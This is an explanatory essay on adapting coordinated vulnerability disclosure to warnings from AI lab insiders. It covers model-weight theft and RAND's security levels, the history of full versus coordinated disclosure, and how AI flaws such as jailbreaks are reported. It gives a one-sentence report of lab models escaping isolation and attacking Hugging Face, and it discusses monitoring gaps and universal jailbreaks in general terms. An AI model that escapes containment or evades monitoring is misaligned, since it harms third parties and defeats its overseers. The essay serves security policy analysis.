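# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for warnings from AI lab insiders

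## Security flaws, AI labs and the people who know their weak points

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual procedure for reporting a security flaw in software. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the company responsible for the software. The details stay secret at first and are published once a fix exists or on a date that both sides know beforehand. The procedure grew out of decades of argument over the fact that news of a flaw helps users protect themselves but also helps attackers who had not noticed it.

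AI labs, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, also have security flaws. The people most likely to notice them are often insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who know of a weakness through their job. An insider who goes public may force the lab to act, but may also alert a thief to the weakness. Security researchers have long faced the same dilemma, which raises the question of how much of their procedure an insider could use. Answering it requires some terms, most of which can be explained using one ordinary bug.

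### An ordinary bug, from discovery to fix

Workhorse Software Services makes accounting software for local governments and has 310 municipal customers in Wisconsin, according to Kovacs in *Flaws in Software Used by Hundreds of Cities and Towns*. James Harrold of Sparrow IT Solutions found two flaws in the software during a security audit and the installation of a new server. The program stored its database connection details in a plain text file, typically in a shared network folder. Its "File" menu also let anyone at the login screen back up the whole database without entering a password. The backup was unencrypted and could be opened on any other copy of the same database software, again without a password. A visitor alone at a town hall computer could therefore copy the town's financial records and possibly its residents' Social Security numbers.

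Each of these problems is a vulnerability, a weakness in a system that someone can use to break its security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles vulnerability reports, defines the term broadly in *Vulnerability*. Its definition covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one, whether they result from programming mistakes or from design and configuration decisions. The Workhorse backup menu was a design decision and worked as its makers intended.

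An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. CERT/CC points out that some exploits only demonstrate that the vulnerability exists. For many bugs, writing an exploit takes skill, so a person can know roughly where a flaw is and still be unable to use it. Exploiting the backup menu took no such skill, because anyone who had read a one-sentence description of the flaw could open the menu and click.

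Harrold was the finder, and Workhorse was the vendor, the organisation responsible for fixing the system. CERT/CC was the coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finder and vendor and can publish if they fail to agree. CERT/CC's *Workhorse Software Services, Inc. software prior to version 1.9.4.48019* (2025), the public notice that closed the case, gives the dates. Workhorse received the first notice of the flaws on 11 June 2025. By 9 July it had encrypted the connection details, and by the end of July it had removed the option to save backups directly, so customers now have to ask its support staff for them. Such a change to existing software is called a patch. CERT/CC published on 19 August, 69 days after the first notice, with a full description of both flaws, the number of the repaired version, and stopgaps for towns that could not update at once. Workhorse added a slightly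 defensive statement that the backup feature had always been optional and that customers' own IT departments decided how people log in to the database.

The patch did not protect a town until somebody there installed it. CERT/CC calls the people who install patches deployers. They are a large part of the reason to publish a flaw after a fix exists, since they need to know that they have something urgent to install. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* gives the reason for keeping quiet before then, which is that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. CERT/CC does not claim to have a formula for balancing deployers' need to know against the risk of helping attackers. It calls disclosure a "wicked problem", one whose requirements are incomplete, contradictory and changing.

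### Why nobody can undo the theft of a model

The AI lab asset that people worry about most is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explained why this attracts thieves by comparing costs. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

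The thief also escapes the lab's controls. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), an interview with the lead author of the RAND study, Nevo said that a lab's monitoring no longer matters once someone else runs the model on their own machines, and that further training can remove the restraints the lab trained into it. The lab can't recall the model either. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably a second, whose weights had already leaked for good by 2024. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

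A stolen copy of a town's database can't be undone either, but a late fix still protects more there than at an AI lab. The Workhorse patch protected every town whose data had not yet been stolen. A lab has one set of weights for a given model, so once someone has copied them, closing the hole protects only the next model. Rodriguez put to Nevo the objection that better models soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo accepted that this matters for competition between countries, though he thought a thief might still gain years. He was mainly concerned about misuse, where it matters much less, because a model that can help someone do something terrible keeps that ability when a stronger one comes out.

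The lab's position is simpler than Workhorse's in one respect, because the lab is both vendor and deployer. Once it repairs its own network, no one else has to update, whereas Workhorse's fix had to reach 310 towns. This removes one of the usual reasons for publishing technical details.

### Five levels of security, by attacker

Calling a lab's weights "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each with a type of attacker that the system should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, along with the people, time and money that RAND assigned to each attacker.

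| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Resources of one such attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who aim at no one in particular | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most professionals who attack opportunistically | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money and expertise but real access |
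| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, and the help of a state |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, and the help of a state |

RAND's definitions require that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 they require only that someone could plausibly claim it can. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and that some of the necessary measures were perhaps five years away.

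SL3 is the first level on RAND's scale that requires protection against insiders, although RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Much of the work of reaching SL3 therefore consists of cutting the number of people with access to the weights and giving the rest an interface that lets them use the model without copying it. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut this number. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless it falls to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

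Nevo offers a calculation that supports the strict side. If a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees who can read the weights, the chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The calculation is only illustrative, since it treats the employees as independent and the 98% is an assumed degree of confidence, not a figure based on measured rates of theft. But even with 99.9% confidence in each of 300 people, the chance of a leak is about 26%.

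How the labs score is disputed. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) describes the same report as placing both below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Insiders are the group that SL3 adds to the scale, and Anthropic was acknowledging that its safeguards did not cover the more skilful ones.

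### Four things an insider may want to report

Insiders' complaints vary, and the word "vulnerability" fits some much better than others. The flaw in the Workhorse backup menu is a useful comparison because it had a specific location, anyone with the program could confirm it, a definite change fixed it, and a description of it would have helped a thief.

A specific security flaw that would let someone copy the weights fits coordinated disclosure in nearly every respect. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability covers overly broad permissions and a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server, even though neither is a programming mistake. The fit is weakest on confirmation, because outsiders cannot test a lab's internal network the way they could install Workhorse's software and try the menu themselves.

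A complaint that a lab's security is generally weak is less specific than a report of a particular flaw. OpenAI employees made this complaint internally for years, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), and "this lab is below SL3" is the same sort of claim in RAND's vocabulary. No single change fixes generally weak security, so there is no obvious date when secrecy could end. The complaint is also less useful to a thief, who learns that an attempt may be worthwhile but not where to make it. But because the claim is vague, a company can easily contest it, as Anthropic did by pointing to what the assessors had not seen. An insider has seen more, but can prove the claim only by citing particular weaknesses, and the complaint then becomes a list of specific flaws.

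The border is blurry from the other direction too. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". In other words, if there are enough ways in, it hardly matters which one has a bug at a given time.

Safety measures are anything a lab relies on to prevent harm from its models, such as monitoring, isolated test environments, or training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Only some of their failures behave like software vulnerabilities. If monitoring misses requests phrased in a certain way, a malicious user who learns the phrasing can get past it, so the insider has as much reason for discretion as Harrold had. A gap in a test environment's isolation is also an ordinary security flaw, even when the attacker who uses it is the lab's own model. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott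 and Hendrycks, 2026) describes such a case, in which OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Disclosing that a measure is missing altogether does not always help attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, raises the possibility that labs never evaluate some of the models they use only in-house, including variants made for safety research. Publishing that omission would embarrass the lab but would probably give an attacker little useful information. Missing monitoring is more like a security flaw, because a would-be abuser who learns of it knows that nobody is watching.

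A lab's failure to meet a public commitment looks least like a vulnerability. The people it injures are those who relied on the promise. OpenAI's published policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, for example, requires additional safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company releases the model. An employee who knew that such a model lacked those safeguards could report the broken commitment without describing how an attacker could get in.

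Proving the breach would be harder. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticises the policy because it either leaves vague or omits which extra measures apply, when, and by what process. Harrold did not have this problem, because whether the menu copied the database was a clear yes-or-no question. Some commitments also concern security itself, so a complaint that a lab broke one could tip off a thief. An example is "The lab promised to restrict access to its weights and has not done so."

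The four kinds of warning overlap, and one discovery can support several of them. Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how much the particular facts would help someone who wanted to do harm, and the kind of warning is only a rough guide to that.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab finds that several hundred staff accounts could copy the weights of an unreleased model. Managers say a fix must wait until after the launch.

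This is a fairly clear case of a specific flaw, because it is a configuration decision with a definite location and a known remedy. It would probably put the lab short of SL3, under which staff should reach the weights only through an interface that resists copying. It may also breach a public commitment, depending on what the lab has promised. An attacker could exploit it by taking over any one of the accounts, without having to corrupt an employee.

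The engineer and the managers disagree about timing. The managers may have a good reason to wait, since a rushed change to permissions could break something in the last weeks before a launch. The engineer can reply that each week of delay leaves several hundred accounts able to copy the weights, and that the lab can never get stolen weights back. If the engineer says this in public, the lab may well act within days, but thieves will also learn that almost any employee's password is worth stealing. And nobody outside the lab can install a patch or switch off a feature in the meantime, as a town clerk in Wisconsin could. Can the engineer press for a fix without telling thieves about the flaw?

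## The argument between full and coordinated disclosure

The engineer's question is old. Most answers to it depend on guesses about how much attackers already know and how quickly the company would act if nobody outside heard about the problem.

### Locksmiths in the 1850s

A. C. Hobbs, an American lock maker, embarrassed the English trade around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851 by picking some of its most respected locks. Some people objected that discussing the weaknesses openly would teach thieves to exploit them. Hobbs and Dodd answered in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than a book could teach them. They compared the case to public reports on how dealers adulterated London milk, which they argued had taught customers to be careful without teaching the milkmen anything. They also expected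 discussion to lead people to invent better locks.

Hobbs and Dodd gave no evidence of what burglars knew, and it may not have been much. Hobbs took sixteen days to pick a forty-year-old Bramah lock, which had iron parts where newer ones had steel. If an expert needed that long, ordinary burglars had probably not picked one before him. Hobbs had also brought out new locks of his own, so he stood to gain when customers doubted his rivals' products. Still, the lock had a weakness, and its owners could not act on it until somebody told them.

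### Bugtraq and the vendors who ignored private reports

Early computer security relied on secrecy. People who found flaws told the vendor quietly or went to CERT, the coordinator founded in 1988 and now called CERT/CC, which alerted the vendor and published once a fix existed. According to *Full Disclosure* (2001), an essay by the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier, this failed because CERT would wait as long as the vendor took, so vendors had no reason to hurry. Some vendors threatened the people who found flaws or ran smear campaigns against them, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

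Complaints from the time support Schneier, though he was arguing for one side. Scott Chasin founded the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993, and The Cyber Post's *Iconic BugTraq security mailing list shuts down after 27 years* (2021) describes it as the first central place where researchers could expose flaws that vendors had refused to patch. In a Bugtraq exchange of April 1994, to which Simmons (1994) contributed, one optimist hoped that the usual time between the discovery of a bug and its widespread repair might fall "from years to months". Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, agreed with another member that CERT's notices contained too little detail to be usable. The notices named a hole and listed the vendors that had a patch, but people running a different version of the same code could not tell whether their version had the hole too.

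Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a vulnerability at once, whether or not a fix exists. As a compromise, some finders announced that a flaw existed but left out the details. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, recalled that vendors responded by denying the flaw or calling it theoretical. In his account, vendors began fixing flaws quickly and consistently only when full disclosure became normal.

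Vendors, for their part, complained that finders sometimes gave them no chance to fix anything. In June 2000, a finder who used the name rain forest puppy told the Bugtraq list in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) that vendors kept appealing to an "unwritten" standard of advance notice, so he wrote one down. The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), gives a vendor five working days to reply to a report and then requires updates at least every five days. If the vendor goes silent, the finder may publish. The policy sets no deadline for the fix itself, and a vendor that keeps talking and gives sensible reasons for delay can expect more time.

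That is a modest demand, and an obstructive vendor could largely meet it by sending polite emails. CERT/CC (2000) went further in the same month. It said that from 9 October it would publish every reported vulnerability 45 days after the report, with exceptions for circumstances such as active attacks. This was a disclosure deadline, a date on which publication goes ahead even if no fix exists, so vendors could no longer keep a flaw secret by doing nothing.

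### Worms and the window of exposure

A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, condemned publishing instructions for exploiting flaws. Five computer worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves) had recently done billions of dollars of damage. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, pointed out that all five exploited flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms contained the same code and file names as the published examples. He also argued that defenders didn't need such instructions, because administrators have to install the patch and can do so without knowing how the attack works, just as people take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

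Culp had strong evidence that publishing working attack code helped the worm writers, because they plainly copied published exploits. But he also wrote that patches had existed long before the worms spread, in some cases for a year. The worms therefore show that publishing exploits is dangerous when people are slow to install patches. His opponents cared mainly about whether vendors would have written those patches without the threat of publicity, and the worms are weak evidence on that question.

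Schneier's *Full Disclosure*, a reply to Culp, centers on the "window of exposure", which he defined as the area under a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when somebody writes an easy-to-use exploit, and falls after a patch, though never to zero because many people don't install it. Secrecy keeps the danger low but can make it last for years, while publication increases the danger but may shorten how long it lasts.

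Making a security hole public can raise or lower an AI lab's risk of theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thieves have a 1% chance each month of stealing the weights through a hole while it is secret, and a 10% chance once it is public. If the monthly chance is *p* and the hole stays open for *n* months, the chance of a theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| What happens | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
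| The hole stays secret and the lab takes two years to fix it | 21% |
| The finder publishes at once and the lab fixes it in one month | 10% |
| The finder publishes at once and the lab needs three months | 27% |
| The finder reports privately with a deadline and the lab fixes it in three months, before publication | 3% |

In the table, immediate publication is better than two years of secrecy if the lab can respond within a month, but worse if the repair takes three months. A private report with a deadline does best by a wide margin, but only because the table is based on the assumption that the deadline gets the lab to act. If the lab ignores it, the finder must either publish an unfixed vulnerability or back down.

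Despite his title, Schneier wanted finders to tell the vendor first, promise to publish in a few weeks, and keep the promise, which would now be called coordinated disclosure with a firm deadline. He agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when the flaws were hard to fix and exploiting them would do serious harm.

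Culp thought finders should wait for the patch and then tell users which products had the flaw, how much damage it could do and how to protect themselves. He and Schneier still disagreed about technical detail. Schneier thought that a vendor would deny a vague warning and dismiss a purely theoretical one, and that nobody could check a patch without demonstration code. They also disagreed about whom to trust. Microsoft was forming a coalition to limit the spread of such details. Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, told SecurityFocus (2001) that this amounted to an "information cartel" and would benefit security vendors.

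### Why Microsoft dropped the word "responsible"

The next attempt to settle the argument was a proposed standard, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, a vendor had to acknowledge a report within 7 days and should try to fix the flaw within 30, or give specific reasons why it could not. The finder should grant extensions to a vendor acting in good faith and bring in a coordinator if the two disagreed. After the patch, the vendor could ask for up to 30 more days before anyone published details that would help someone write an exploit. Christey and Wysopal warned vendors not to rely on this grace period, since an attacker can study a patch and work out what it changed.

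Christey and Wysopal's draft set requirements for both sides and used "responsible" only to mean following a formal, repeatable process. According to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, the proposal grew out of discussions at a Microsoft conference in November 2001, and much of the criticism still concerned its definition of responsible disclosure. In *Responsibility RFC*, Guninski, who published many flaws himself, complained that the draft resembled Culp's essay. The draft expired in October 2002.

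The word "responsible" stayed in use, but with a narrower meaning. Katie Moussouris explained in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that most vendors took "responsible disclosure" to mean telling only the vendor until it issued a patch. By that definition, a finder who published an unpatched flaw was irresponsible no matter how long the vendor had known about it, so vendors could win the argument just by using the term. Wysopal, who had put "responsible" in the title of his draft, now called the word "too loaded" and suggested "coordinated disclosure" instead.

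Microsoft admitted in Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that its switch to "coordinated" was mostly a change of name. It still thought that publishing details before a patch usually put customers at unnecessary risk. But it accepted earlier publication if attacks were already under way, with finder and vendor working together to tell users how to protect themselves. Moussouris liked this trigger because many independent parties can observe attacks on widely used software. That would rarely be true at an AI lab. If a thief used one of the engineer's several hundred accounts, probably only the lab's own security staff could notice.

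Her post also suggested that finders whose vendor would not respond publish an advisory with limited details and no demonstration of the attack. Rain forest puppy had called such partial warnings futile, because other people are then likely to find the same flaw and may not follow any disclosure policy. Partial warnings are still disputed. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, describes how Google's bug-hunting team began publicly naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details under a 90-day deadline. He liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also noted that Google benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors, and the same could have been said of Hobbs.

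### The case for leaving flaws alone

Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) questioned an assumption both camps shared, that finding and fixing flaws makes people safer. He argued that if no attacker would ever have found a flaw, discovering and publishing it creates attacks that would not otherwise have happened, because many users are slow to install the patch. The search makes users safer overall only if it removes a noticeable share of the flaws that attackers would have found later. Rescorla looked at how fast people kept finding flaws in the same software and could not rule out that the rate stayed constant over long periods. If software holds so many flaws that removing some makes no visible difference, publication clearly exposes users to attacks, and it is doubtful that it protects them.

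An essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, similarly suggests that in some cases the public faces little or no danger until "some yahoo" publishes a flaw with an exploit. But the essay argues that the real problem arises when somebody has discovered a flaw and the owners try to suppress it indefinitely. That is also a good reply to Rescorla, at least in the engineer's case. His argument is mainly about whether to look for flaws, and the engineer has already found one. The managers know about it, and any colleague who looks at the permissions can find it again. The safety of silence depends heavily on how often this kind of rediscovery happens, where somebody else independently finds the same flaw.

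Rescorla's argument also depends on how mass-market software is fixed. A vendor has to ship a patch to protect its customers, and anyone who studies the patch may find the flaw. By contrast, an AI lab can remove several hundred permissions on its internal network in an afternoon without any outsider learning that they existed. His reasoning supports keeping the technical details secret, perhaps permanently, but it doesn't justify leaving the hole open.

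### Attacks after publication

People on both sides long argued from experience about the effect of publishing vulnerability details. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) stated that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public, citing ten years of the company's experience but no figures. Some researchers have tried to measure the effect.

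In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used data from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers, to compare attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with a patch. On average, the patched flaws drew the most attacks. When a vendor patched a flaw that had not been public, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. The spike fits Christey and Wysopal's warning about attackers who study patches, although attack counts alone can't prove that these attackers did so.

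Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied attacks on 960 clients of an American security company for *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), using alerts from intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious network traffic. They found that immediate disclosure made attacks spread sooner and reach slightly more of the possible targets, but slightly reduced the total volume of attacks. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they again found that full disclosure brought attacks forward and spread them across more targets, but it had no effect on the total number of attacks.

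So Microsoft seems to have been right that publication raises the risk, at least early on, but these studies did not find a large, lasting increase in attacks. The lack of a lasting increase may not be as reassuring for an AI lab. The total number of attacks matters when there are millions of computers and each break-in does limited damage. But a lab loses its weights the first time an attack succeeds, so bringing attacks forward to a time when the hole is still open could matter more than adding to their number. Honeypots and routine alerts also mostly capture opportunists, whereas the thieves who worry labs most choose their target and may try hard not to set off an alert.

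### Swire's model of when secrecy works

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each slogan is right in its own setting because the settings differ in how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
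|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclose |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep the secret | Information sharing: weigh the two, and tell defenders selectively if possible |

Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* gives the example of booby traps at a military base, whose locations belong in the military box. An intruder may get only one attempt, so a hidden trap works well. But an attacker can buy a copy of mass-market software and attack it thousands of times at home. Swire defended the model on the Full Disclosure mailing list, writing that secrecy becomes less effective when attackers make many attempts, learn from each one, and tell each other what they learned. The security expert Adam Shostack objected that outsiders can rarely estimate how much attackers learn, and Swire agreed in a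 reply on Shostack's blog that this is often hard. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask than for reaching an answer.

Defenders also differ between the settings. An army knows who its own people are and can order them to strengthen a wall, but the maker of popular software can't reach all its users without also reaching attackers, and can't order anyone to install a patch. The 310 towns using Workhorse's accounting program were in the second situation, where disclosure does more good.

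The engineer's several hundred accounts look much more like the military base. An outsider can't easily test a lab's internal permissions, and each attempt risks detection. Staff and any AI agents working inside the network can test them more easily, so secrecy protects less against them. The defenders are employees the lab can identify and instruct. On Swire's model, publishing the details would help thieves a lot and teach the defenders almost nothing.

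But the military box assumes that the chain of command will put defences in place, and here the managers have decided to wait until after the launch. Publicity could still help by putting pressure on them. For that, outsiders need to believe that the lab has a serious problem, but they may not need to know which accounts can copy the weights. Schneier's recollection that vendors denied vague warnings is the main reason to doubt that the engineer could convince them without that detail.

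### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed AI researchers borrowing conclusions from this debate without checking that they applied to AI. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics of the staged release also used the language of computer security. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws.

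Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication by asking whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. On RAND's scale of attackers, a description of a hole in a lab's network would therefore probably help a crime syndicate more than it would help the most capable states, which might find the hole themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

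Software does well on both. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Physical locks do worse. In 2003, 150 years after Hobbs, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Building owners could fully fix the problem only by giving up master keys.

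Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. The fraud exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

They wrote about research that outsiders could misuse, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to an insider who knows of a flaw at a lab. The part about fixes applies most directly, and it leads to different conclusions for a lab's infrastructure and for its models' behaviour.

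Flaws in infrastructure are often easier to fix than flaws in ordinary software. The lab can fully correct the engineer's permissions centrally, without customers installing anything, so Shevlane and Dafoe's worry about missing fixes doesn't apply to this flaw. That is a strong reason to report it to the lab but a weak reason to publish the details, since the only organisation that can use them to fix it already has them.

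Other infrastructure problems take much longer to fix. RAND thought in 2024 that some of the measures needed to stop the most capable states were perhaps five years away. An insider who published exact weaknesses of that kind would expose a critical system that nobody can easily fix, which Schneier himself opposed.

Model behaviour is harder to repair. Suppose an insider finds a style of phrasing that gets a model to help with something dangerous. The lab can train the model further or add a filter, and if the model runs on the lab's own servers, every user gets the change at once. But the lab can't test every phrasing, so it usually can't show that no others work. If it has released the weights, it also can't update the copies people have already downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe were concerned about a similar situation, in which publication helps attackers and the defence remains incomplete.

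Swire's model instead favours wider disclosure here. Anyone with an account can try thousands of phrasings, learn from each refusal and post the successes online, so secrecy about an AI model's behaviour is likely to lose its effectiveness faster than secrecy about a lab's internal network. Other defenders may also need the information. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that some flaws affect many developers' systems at once, but the organisations that receive reports don't share them by default. Such a flaw belongs in Swire's information-sharing box, because the insider's employer is only one of the companies that ought to hear about it.

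It also complicates the timing. With ordinary software, the release of a patch is a natural time to end the embargo, the period in which those who know of a flaw keep its details secret. There is no such time for a model that the lab can only partly repair. If the parties agree to wait for a complete fix, the lab could keep the flaw secret for as long as the model is in use, the same arrangement that drove people to Bugtraq in 1993.

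## How outsiders report flaws in AI systems

Since about 2021, security and AI researchers have been trying to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI models. Their proposals are mainly for people outside the labs, who test a finished model much as any customer could. Insiders are in a different position, but these proposals are the closest thing AI has to an established disclosure procedure. The researchers also had to decide how to handle flaws that a lab can only partly fix.

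### Why a jailbreak is an awkward vulnerability

A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by disguising the purpose of a request. CERT/CC's broad definition of a vulnerability probably covers jailbreaks, since they let someone violate a security policy. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number, uses a narrower definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that a CVE flaw must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some component. A chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent, or a model can rank job applicants unfairly, while running normally and leaking nobody's data.

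In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, CERT/CC researchers Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) ran a thought experiment in which flaws in machine-learning systems were given numbers in the CVE catalogue. Spring saw no clear line of communication between the academics who knew how learning algorithms fail and the people who ran systems built on them, and thought the numbers might help to create one. The few real cases were handled inconsistently. Cattell and colleagues mention a Proofpoint email filter that got a CVE number because attackers could build a copy of its model. A Cylance malware detector that researchers had learned to fool got a notice from CERT/CC but no number.

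A more basic difficulty is that everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only require some new training data. A simple method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Other systems produce outputs that their developers consider unacceptable even once. Between these extremes, a finder and a vendor can agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether it has a flaw.

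Reports of bias are especially hard to settle. The finder may have chosen unrepresentative examples, and often only the vendor has the data to show whether they are representative. But a vendor can also reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check.

Labs and researchers also disagree about whether such flaws can be fixed. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quote OpenAI's view that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and cite Google's view that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both sides may be right, and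 an embargo on one jailbreak can end when that jailbreak is fixed, even if the model's general weakness never goes away.

Publishing on that end date is safe only if every affected company knows about the flaw. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models, using only combinations of simple, public techniques. If a finder tells one lab about a jailbreak and publishes it after that lab's fix, attackers can try it on other companies' models.

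It is also hard to warn people about these flaws without revealing how to exploit them. The owner of ordinary software can often check whether it has a flaw without attacking it, for example by looking up the version number. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argued that this seems less true of machine-learning systems, and that reports about them should therefore include working exploits more often.

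### Judging a model by its own documentation

Cattell and colleagues proposed a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It replaces "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The vendor states the intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes what the model is for and where it falls short. For example, the vendor of a malware detector might promise in the card that the detector wrongly flags only one harmless file in a thousand. The vendor might also exclude a known way of disguising files that it has no plans to counter.

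A finder submits sample inputs, the outputs they produced, and an argument that these violate the card. The vendor first checks that the inputs produce those outputs. It then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and contradicts the stated intent. It can reject the report, or ask for more data if the samples look unrepresentative. A finder who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which can ask the vendor for its own data and recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection.

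The panel is the biggest departure from ordinary practice. Normally, if a vendor rejects a report, the finder can only publish it and campaign for recognition. Cattell and colleagues wanted panellists to be able to see evidence too sensitive to show the finder. A similar panel could suit an insider, whose disagreement with managers is likely to depend on records that neither side can make public.

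An obvious weakness of the process is that the vendor writes the document. If a company promises little, outsiders can report few flaws, and Cattell and colleagues called the card for one Mistral model too sparse for their process. They suggested that once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose should count as in scope whatever the card says, but they did not specify how many people would be enough.

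The process was untested when Cattell described it in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of a later trial, held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The organisers had made the model card's claims too ambitious to give participants plenty to attack.

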